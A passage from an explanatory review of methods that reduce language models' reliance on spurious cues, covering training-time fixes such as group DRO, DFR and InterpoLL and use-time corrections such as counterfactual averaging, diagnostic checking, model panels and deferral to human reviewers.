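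After 20 passes, the model trained with group DRO was right on 99% of the training pairs even in the worst group, partly because it had memorised them. When every group's loss is close to zero, the weights hardly change and group DRO has little left to correct. Stopping after three passes prevented this. Group DRO then did better than ordinary training on the worst group's training pairs (83.3% against 78.6%) but worse on average. Both differences also appeared on new pairs.

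Early stopping is a form of *regularisation*, restricting a model so that it can't fit its training data too closely. Another form, a strong penalty on large parameters, worked well for image classifiers but did not help BERT on MultiNLI.

The groups don't have to be exactly right for training to improve worst-group accuracy. In one test on CelebA, the researchers replaced the label "male" with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct labels and 37.8% under ordinary training.

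### Retraining only the last layer

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. A program can find negation words, but people usually have to read a comment to decide which identities it mentions. *Deep feature reweighting* (DFR), a method by Polina Kirichenko and colleagues, needs far fewer group labels.

A classifier like BERT has an *encoder*, which turns a text into a list of numbers called features, and a last layer, which weighs the features to score each label. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) refits only the last layer after training, using a small held-out set with equal numbers of examples from each group. This can work if the encoder already represents the relevant content and the last layer gives the shortcut cue too much weight.

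Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, point out that developers often choose an encoder before refitting its last layer. An encoder that performs poorly with its original last layer may have features that would support a better one. Their method therefore refits every candidate's last layer before choosing. It averaged 87.0% worst-group accuracy, against 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same access to group labels. It needs group labels for the held-out data but not for the training data.

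### Learning from a first model's mistakes

*Just Train Twice*, by Evan Liu and colleagues, uses a first model's mistakes to find minority examples. It trains that model in the ordinary way, then trains a second with several copies of each example the first got wrong.

Suppose the first model labels every MultiNLI pair that contains a negation word as a contradiction. It will get 11,158 pairs right and 3,513 wrong, and the wrong ones are the minority examples. If each mistake counts five times in the second round of training, contradictions fall from 76% to 39% of the total weight among these pairs, so the negation word becomes a much weaker cue.

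Retraining with extra weight on the first model's mistakes depends on that model making enough of them. Ravuru and Srivastava left the method out of their CivilComments tests because BERT's error rate was only about 3%, which left too few mistakes to upweight in the second round. On HANS, which tests whether models are misled by word overlap, the method raised BERT's accuracy by about 6 points but lowered RoBERTa's by 2. It also adds weight to examples that the first model got wrong because they were mislabelled or simply hard.

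*InterpoLated Learning* (InterpoLL), from Korakakis and colleagues, also starts from mistakes, but it weakens the cue instead of changing the weights. A very small model sorts the training data, and the examples it gets wrong count as minority examples. During training, InterpoLL mixes the encoder's features for each majority example with those of a random minority example that has the same label:

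mixed features = (1 − *m*) × majority features + *m* × minority features

The share *m* is a random number between 0 and 0.5. For example, a feature might be 1 when a negation word is present and 0 when it is absent. With an *m* of 0.25, a contradiction with "never", mixed with one that has no negation word, gets a value of 0.75. An entailment without a negation word, mixed with one that has "never", gets 0.25. Mixing therefore halves the difference between the two labels on this feature, but it does not change any feature that all contradictions share.

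InterpoLL raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 62.4% to 75.6% and its accuracy on minority examples in CivilComments from 63.5% to 73.9%. Group DRO reached 72.5% and 69.5% on the same tests. Average accuracy on ordinary test data fell by half a point or less, and training took five hours instead of four.

Korakakis and colleagues also tested training with 5% of the examples mislabeled. Accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI pairs fell from 84.6% to 64.8% with InterpoLL and from 84.9% to 41.8% with ordinary training. So few wrong labels don't usually lower accuracy this much, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

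### Doing without group labels altogether

Developers who train without group labels often still use those labels to choose settings, such as how many times to count each mistake. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*, instead choose the settings that give the highest accuracy on the worst-performing class, which requires only class labels.

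Their method refits the last layer twice on held-out data. In the first round, the model learns to report an amount of evidence *e* for each of *K* labels, which gives both a probability and a measure of uncertainty *u*:

P(label *k*) = (e_k + 1) / S

*u* = *K* / S, where S is the sum of (*e* + 1) over all labels

If the evidence for three labels is 12, 0 and 0, S is 15, the first label has a probability of 87%, and *u* is 0.2. With no evidence, each label has a probability of one third and *u* is 1. In the second round, the method uses *u* to set how much each mistake counts.

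The paper states that its formula upweights mistakes, and that they count more when the model was uncertain. But the published formula gives a weight of 1 to every example the model got right and *u* to every example it got wrong. Since *u* can't exceed 1, mistakes never count more than correct answers. It is therefore unclear how much the uncertainty contributes. The second round also samples each class equally often, which could explain part of the gain on CivilComments, where toxic comments are scarce.

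Ye and colleagues compared the methods on BERT:

| Method | Group labels needed | MultiNLI, worst group | MultiNLI, average | CivilComments, worst group | CivilComments, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 67.9% | 82.4% | 57.4% | 92.6% |
| Just Train Twice | to choose settings | 72.6% | 78.6% | 69.3% | 91.1% |
| DFR | for held-out data | 70.8% | 81.7% | 81.8% | 87.5% |
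| Evidential alignment | none | 74.5% | 80.6% | 80.2% | 87.1% |

Evidential alignment had the highest worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI and did almost as well as DFR on CivilComments. These scores are hard to compare with those in other papers, because DFR's worst-group accuracy on CivilComments is 81.8% in this comparison but about 70% both in Korakakis and colleagues' tests and in the original result that Ravuru and Srivastava cite.

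### UNMASK: finding the shortcut first

UNMASK, the program Ravuru and Srivastava used to test which cues a classifier relies on, can also search for the cues and correct for them. GPT-4o reads small batches of training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. UNMASK keeps a pattern only if it is associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another. For MultiNLI, this reduced 625 proposals to ten. After testing which patterns the classifier uses, UNMASK runs the code for those patterns on the training data to sort the examples into groups without human annotators.

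On CivilComments, DFR worked as well with these groups as with hand-labelled ones. It raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa. The patterns covered six of the dataset's eight identities but missed "male" and "female". The ten single words most strongly tied to a label were all insults, and when the researchers used those words instead of the patterns, DFR reached 64.8%.

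One of UNMASK's ten patterns consists of insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Removing them changed the classifiers' answers more than removing any other pattern, but an insult is real evidence that a comment is toxic. The test shows that a model relies on a cue, and a person still has to judge whether that reliance is wrong.

DFR gave the highest worst-group accuracy on CivilComments but did no better than ordinary training on HANS. For BERT, the table compares DFR with retraining the whole model on the same groups and with a *product of experts*, which trains the main model together with a simple model that is given only the cues. The simple model already accounts for what the cues can predict, so the main model has to learn the rest. Developers discard the simple model after training.

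| Method | CivilComments, worst group | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.0% | 52.4% |
| DFR (last layer only) | 71.8% | no gain |
| Retraining the whole model | 67.0% | 56.8% |
| Product of experts | 66.0% | 63.8% |

The likely reason is that a new last layer can only use features the encoder already computes. In CivilComments, the encoder separates toxic from harmless comments fairly well, and identity words mostly push the answer towards "toxic". New weights can cancel that push. In MultiNLI, a different cue points to each of the three labels: word overlap to entailment, negation to contradiction and a long hypothesis to neutral.

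HANS also requires a model to track who did what to whom, which the encoder may not represent clearly. For example, "The judge thanked the lawyer" doesn't follow from "The lawyer thanked the judge", although the words are the same. After ordinary training, BERT recognised only about 10% of the cases where one sentence used the other's words without following from it. If its features barely record who thanked whom, no weighting of them can give the right answer. Retraining the whole model on the same groups also changes the features, so the gain from doing so fits this explanation.

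The explanation may be incomplete, since DFR raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 62.4% to 72.3% in Korakakis and colleagues' tests. Details of the method seem to matter a lot. When Ravuru and Srivastava followed the original DFR recipe, BERT's accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI pairs was 51.5%, 72.1% and 79.7% in three runs that differed only in their random starting point.

### Limits

All these methods need a way to find the shortcut. UNMASK can find only shortcuts that a line of code can check for. This excludes topic and writing style, so UNMASK would probably miss a bias against a dialect. Methods based on a first model's mistakes don't require anyone to name the shortcut, but they assume that those mistakes reveal it.

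Reducing a model's reliance on a cue also makes it less accurate wherever the cue still holds. Test data usually have the same correlations as the training data, so average accuracy tends to fall. On CivilComments, evidential alignment lowered it from 92.6% to 87.1%, or 55 more mistakes per 1,000 comments. Treating some groups much better may justify those extra mistakes.

A training method can also raise the worst-group score by moving errors from one group to another, as some of the optimised prompts described earlier did. The product of experts raised BERT's worst-group accuracy on CivilComments by 7 points, but the mean accuracy over the 16 groups stayed at about 77.6%, so losses in some groups must have roughly cancelled the gains in others.

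The methods also depend on the minority examples in training resembling those the model will encounter later. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, tested this with CelebA by including only blond men without glasses in the training set and only blond men with glasses in the test set. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3% on the original data to 59.8%, and DFR's fell from 80.7% to 50.3%. Group DRO's average accuracy hardly changed, so it did not reveal this drop.

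A milder change did much less harm. When the researchers changed which species of waterbird appeared against land in a set of bird photographs, group DRO's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 91.7%. Both figures were measured after they had corrected some wrong labels in the original data.

Jo and colleagues propose training on features shifted slightly in whichever direction most increases the loss. The largest allowed shift is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples in the group, because a smaller sample represents its group less reliably. Features in a group with a hundredth as many examples can therefore be shifted up to ten times as far. This method raised worst-group accuracy on the altered CelebA from 59.8% to 72.1%, still far below the original level. They tested only images, but a text classifier could face the same problem if the harmless comments about a religion in its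 training data were mostly about politics and those it later had to classify were mostly about food.

Most of these tests used small encoders like BERT, which has about 110 million parameters. The largest model Korakakis and colleagues tested was T5-3B, which has about 3 billion. InterpoLL raised T5-3B's accuracy on HANS from 78.9% to 84.5%, and its average gain over five tests was as large as the gain for models a tenth of its size.

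Evidence on large generative models seems scarce. Matton and colleagues succeeded with balanced data in models of up to 12 billion parameters, which is encouraging, but they had created the correlation themselves and knew exactly what to balance. Pretraining text has no labels to balance, and an open-ended answer to a medical question doesn't belong to one of six groups. Refitting the last layer is also riskier in a generative model, because the model uses that layer to choose every word in every task.

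## Corrections made when the model is used

Most people who use a language model can't retrain it, but they can change the prompt, ask the model several times, add information from elsewhere or hand the case to a person. These remedies address different causes of error, so the choice depends on why the model is failing.

### Averaging over edited versions of a case

If a model judges a biography differently depending on whether it describes a man or a woman, a user can submit both versions and average the results. Matton and colleagues call this *counterfactual test-time augmentation* (CTTA). It has four steps:

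1. Name the cue and list its possible values, such as "man" and "woman".
2. Have a language model rewrite the text once for each value, changing nothing else.
3. Ask the classifier for the probability of the label on each version.
4. Take a weighted average:

final probability = Σ w(s) × P(label | version with value s)

Otherwise identical biographies of a man and a woman produce the same two versions, so they get the same result.

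The simplest choice is *uniform weights*, which count every version equally. In the earlier example of paralegals and attorneys, the cue lowered the log-odds of "paralegal" by 2.94 for men and raised them by 2.94 for women. Averaging then gives these probabilities of "paralegal":

| From the content alone | Version about a man | Version about a woman | Uniform average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 28% | 99% | 64% |
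| 73% | 13% | 98% | 55% |
| 27% | 2% | 87% | 45% |
| 2% | 0.1% | 28% | 14% |

The averages rank the four people correctly. Matton and colleagues prove that any fixed weights preserve the ranking if their model of the shortcut holds, because stronger content raises the probability on every version and so raises the average. But the averages are too close to 50%, so they are poorly calibrated. A cutoff of 50% still works here because the two shifts are equal and opposite, but someone who acts on any probability above 10% would wrongly act on the last case.

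### Weights taken from the model

The best weight for a version is the probability, in the training data, that a person described by this content has that version's value of the cue. In the example, 95% of the paralegals in the training data were women and 95% of the attorneys were men. If the content makes "paralegal" 88% likely, the person is a woman with probability 0.88 × 0.95 + 0.12 × 0.05, or 84%. Weighting the two versions by 84% and 16% gives a final probability of 88%, the same as the probability based on the content alone.

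Users rarely have the training data, so Matton and colleagues estimate the weights from the model. They measure the probability the model assigns to the text of each version, then rescale these probabilities to add up to 1. This works only if the model's text probabilities reflect the same data as its classifications, and if the edits are equally natural. An awkward rewrite would get a low probability for reasons unrelated to gender. The method also needs the probability of every word, which some commercial services don't provide.

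Their procedure, Select-CTTA, therefore runs three tests on a batch of unlabelled cases:

- Changing the cue must shift the log-odds by at least 0.5 on average, enough to move a probability from 50% to 62%. With a smaller shift, the choice of weights hardly matters.
- The median weight of any one version must not exceed 80%. Lopsided weights can mean that one kind of edit reads less naturally.
- The version that favours "paralegal" must get more weight when the content also points to "paralegal", with a rank correlation of at least 0.5.

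If any test fails, the procedure uses uniform weights. This is safer because uniform weights affect only calibration, while inaccurate estimated weights can also distort the ranking.

### How well averaging works

Matton and colleagues tested Select-CTTA on the six models described earlier, with the training correlation reversed. The table shows AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking:

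| Task and fine-tuning | No correction | Ordinary calibration | Select-CTTA | Training on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation, all words | 0.271 | 0.271 | 0.930 | 0.938 |
| Occupation, answer only | 0.378 | 0.378 | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| Occupation, none | 0.762 | 0.762 | 0.792 | – |
| Maths, all words | 0.062 | 0.062 | 0.725 | 0.688 |
| Maths, answer only | 0.077 | 0.077 | 0.676 | 0.791 |
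| Maths, none | 0.113 | 0.113 | 0.609 | – |

As expected, ordinary calibration left every ranking unchanged. Averaging did about as well as balanced training on occupations, and it required neither labelled data nor access to the weights.

The gain for occupations was small in models without fine-tuning because they had made little use of gender, so there was little shortcut to remove. Most of their remaining errors came from misjudging the content, which averaging can't fix.

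Another correction is to calibrate the model separately for men and women. One version, based on short biographies that revealed nothing about the person's work, scored 0.933 on occupations with all-word fine-tuning and 0.806 without fine-tuning. But the same approach scored only 0.111 on the maths task with all-word fine-tuning, so it is less dependable than averaging.

Like the training methods, Select-CTTA reduces performance where the cue still holds. On test data with the original correlation, it lowered the occupation score from 0.988 to 0.921. The user also has to know the cue and be able to edit it. Claude Opus made the gender edits, and the test included only paralegal biographies that it could rewrite successfully, so results may be worse on texts that are harder to edit. Dialect would probably be harder to change without altering the meaning. A patient's sex or ancestry can also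 be real evidence about a disease, and averaging over it would discard that evidence.

### Instructions and longer reasoning

*Out-of-context prompting*, an older method, has the model edit the text itself. Cotta and Maddison (2024), in *Test-Time Fairness and Robustness in Large Language Models*, had a model rewrite a text to hide an attribute such as gender, insert a randomly chosen value for that attribute, and then answer. They usually repeated this three times and took the majority answer. The method reduced the gap in predictions between groups in 23 of 27 combinations of task and model. In Matton and colleagues' tests without fine-tuning, it scored 0.777 on occupations and 0.552 on maths, somewhat below Select-CTTA.

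Cotta and Maddison also tried simpler prompts. The best of six instructions to avoid bias reduced the gap in 14 of the 27 combinations, and asking the model to reason step by step reduced it in 13. A change with no real effect would appear to help about as often. All three models tested date from 2024 or earlier.

Instructions seem to work better when they specify the problem, as in the earlier tests of personal advice. But users can specify it only if they already suspect what the model will miss.

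Longer reasoning can help a model use knowledge it already has, as it did when models compared the lengths of rivers, but it can also reduce accuracy when a problem looks familiar. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* tested models on trivial questions worded to resemble famous puzzles. One question gave the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 often recognised the puzzle and tried to apply its complicated solution, and their accuracy fell as they reasoned for longer. Adding irrelevant mathematics tended to raise accuracy, most clearly for OpenAI's o3, probably because it made the puzzle harder to recognise. These models are from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

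### Checking the evidence for each diagnosis

ECR-Agent, the diagnostic program by Chen and colleagues, uses a more structured kind of reasoning designed to keep a familiar pattern from hiding the decisive detail. One prompt asks the model for five possible diagnoses. Another asks it to list the patient's findings without any diagnosis, marking each as present, absent or not mentioned.

The program then searches medical databases for evidence that would separate the five diagnoses, and compares it with the findings. It also works backwards from each diagnosis to the signs that the disease should produce. If an expected sign is missing, the program checks the case again, and if it still finds nothing, the diagnosis loses points:

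score = w₁ × matches − w₂ × conflicts − w₃ × missing signs

The model gives its final answer after seeing these scores, its first impressions and similar solved cases.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with the young man whose history of a collapsed lung they had replaced with a history of a blood clot. The program found four matches for a blocked lung artery. For a collapsed lung, it found two matches, one missing sign and one piece of evidence against. With every weight set to 1, the correct diagnosis, a blocked lung artery, scores 4 and a collapsed lung scores 0.

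Some of the evidence behind those scores is wrong, though. The program counts a history of collapsed lung as a match, although in the altered case a relative had the condition and the patient no longer did. It also wrongly treats the earlier clot as ruling out a collapsed lung. The sign it marks as missing is a scan showing the collapse, but the patient's account mentions no scans, and the program does not penalise the rival diagnosis for lacking one. Counting findings also ignores how strong each one is as evidence and how common each disease is.

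The table compares ECR-Agent with the model it uses, Qwen3-32B, and with two panels built from the same model. The last three columns cover only the pairs whose original case each system solved, and the first of them is the Bias Trap Rate:

| System | Originals solved | Both cases solved | Kept the old diagnosis | Solved the altered case | Gave a third diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B alone | 40% | 12% | 43% | 29% | 27% |
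| ECR-Agent, checking only | 55% | 20% | 38% | 36% | 26% |
| ECR-Agent, after learning | 69% | 24% | 34% | 35% | 31% |
| MDAgent panel | 30% | 10% | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| DyLAN panel | 32% | 8% | 42% | 25% | 33% |

Checking alone lowered the Bias Trap Rate from 43.5% to 38.3%. After the program learned from 853 training cases, with GPT-5 correcting its mistakes, the rate fell to 33.8%. Chen and colleagues built the training pairs the same way as the test pairs, so the program may partly have learned what kind of detail the test changes.

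The share of altered cases solved stayed at about 35% while third diagnoses became more common, so the second drop also did not come from solving a larger share of them. This comparison may be slightly unfair to the final version, because it solved many more originals and the extra pairs may be harder. The share of all pairs with both answers right doubled, but only to a quarter.

ECR-Agent is most useful when the model has missed a finding. It can still fail if it gets the strength of the finding wrong, or if it treats a finding's absence from the record as evidence that the patient doesn't have it.

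### Panels of models

Panels work best when their members make different mistakes. Copies of one model learned from the same text, so they are likely to share majority defaults. Both panels in the table solved fewer original cases than the single model and had only slightly lower Bias Trap Rates. Chen and colleagues think that discussion reinforced the common answer, which is plausible, but they did not test this directly.

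Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, compared discussion with revising alone. Three copies of a small open model answered a question, read one another's answers and revised their own. Other copies revised their answers alone for the same number of rounds. Discussion raised accuracy over the initial majority vote by about one percentage point for two of the three models tested, with no clear gain for the third. But all three copies agreed on a wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often after discussion than after working alone.

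When the copies began with a two-to-one split and ended in agreement, they settled on the initial majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time. They often seemed to adopt it before thinking it through. One experiment looked at copies of Qwen3.5-9B that would go on to change their answers, and interrupted them before they had written any reasoning. At that point, 65% of the copies that had been in a discussion already gave the new answer, compared with 22% of those working alone.

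Batra and colleagues express the loss of independence as a number of effective voters:

effective voters = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between whether one copy is right and whether another is. Three copies are equivalent to two independent voters when the correlation is 0.25, and to about one when it is 0.95. On questions where the copies initially disagreed, the effective number of voters was 1.02 to 1.07 after twelve rounds of discussion, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 without discussion. Unanimity after a long discussion is therefore little better evidence than a single answer.

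Always siding with the dissenter would be worse than always siding with the majority. In *Minority Sentinel* (2026), models split two to one on 686 questions, and the dissenter was right on 25.5% of them. A user needs evidence about which answer is right, such as a clinical finding that only one of the diagnoses explains.

Another option is to assign one panel member to argue against the group. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which panels with such a member raised accuracy on difficult diagnoses from 0% to 76%. The starting accuracy of 0% suggests the experiment used cases the models were known to get wrong, so the gain on ordinary cases would probably be much smaller.

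### Asking for missing details

If the decisive detail isn't in the prompt, the model has to ask for it. A question is worth asking if the answer could change what to do. In the first section's example, a patient needed a further test if the chance of disease was above 2%. The model should therefore ask about a finding that would raise the chance from 1% to 17%, but not about one that would raise it only to 1.5%.

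Braitsch and colleagues tested whether models request the information they need. They gave 32 models 20 difficult cases of blood cancer, each in three rounds, from a first consultation to detailed genetic results. The models could request one piece of information at a time and decide when to answer. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 68.1%, on a scale that weighted diagnosis, alternative diagnoses and treatment equally.

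On average, the models obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the last. Some requested only one or two items in that round and never received genetic results that were important for choosing a treatment. Models that obtained more information scored higher overall (correlation 0.69).

That correlation doesn't prove that asking more questions would improve a given model, because a stronger model may both ask better questions and interpret the answers better. The study did not test a remedy such as a checklist. About a third of the requests failed because they were invalid or were for results not yet available, so more questions would help only if they were well chosen.

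Braitsch and colleagues also report that models rarely recovered from early mistakes. Of the first-round diagnoses that were wrong or incomplete, 66% were still wrong or incomplete in the last round. But 51% of the diagnoses that were correct at first were also wrong or incomplete in the last round, mostly because it required a more precise diagnosis. The stricter standard could therefore partly explain why the models seemed to stick to early answers.

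### Looking up similar cases

When a model knows too little about a rare disease, a user can give it descriptions of similar patients. The grade-prediction experiment in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* offers indirect evidence that this can work. In that experiment, worked examples improved predictions because the models looked for the students most similar to the new one and used their grades as a guide. ECR-Agent also looks up solved cases, but Chen and colleagues added the lookup together with other kinds of learning, so its separate contribution is unknown.

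Searching for similar cases can also mislead a model. The altered patient with chest pain differs from a patient with a collapsed lung only in the decisive detail, so a search for the most similar case could return a patient with a collapsed lung. Looking up cases of each competing diagnosis might avoid this, since the model could then compare the details that separate them. The cases also have to be reliable, and there may be none for a newly described disease.

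### Passing the case to a person

A system can also answer only when the model is confident and leave the other cases to a person. This works if the model is unsure when it is wrong, but a majority default can be confident and wrong. After all-word fine-tuning on skewed data, Matton and colleagues' occupation models gave probabilities that were off by an average of 57 percentage points when the correlation was reversed.

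Deferral can even lower accuracy on the cases that the model still answers. Suppose a model is right about 50 of 100 people from a small group. It is confident about 40 of the 100 but right about only 10 of those 40. If it defers on the other 60, its accuracy falls from 50% on the whole group to 25% on the people it still classifies. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that deferral can do this to the groups on which a model already does worst, and can widen the accuracy gap between groups. If the user knows which cue to suspect, an answer that changes when only that cue is changed is a better reason to defer than low confidence.

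Confidence-based deferral can also send a disproportionate share of minority cases to human reviewers. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) tested several strategies on tweets, where the rarest class made up 3.2% of the training data. Every strategy deferred that class disproportionately often. This is useful if the reviewers are better than the model and have time for the extra cases. Otherwise, people in small groups may wait longer or get no answer.

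Limiting the error rate in every group doesn't solve this problem because, as *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) points out, a group with a high error rate will then get fewer answers. Developers therefore need to track how often the system answers each group as well as how often it is right. Researchers who drop the unanswered cases can also get misleading estimates, as happened with the voters Claude Haiku left unlabelled.

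The reviewer needs to know why the case was sent to them. In the experiment described earlier, clinicians took a hidden prediction as a sign that the patient was healthy. An explicit note that the model was uncertain might prevent that mistake. Adding the model's explanation could do harm. Braitsch and colleagues cite research in which such explanations made health professionals rely too much on a model.
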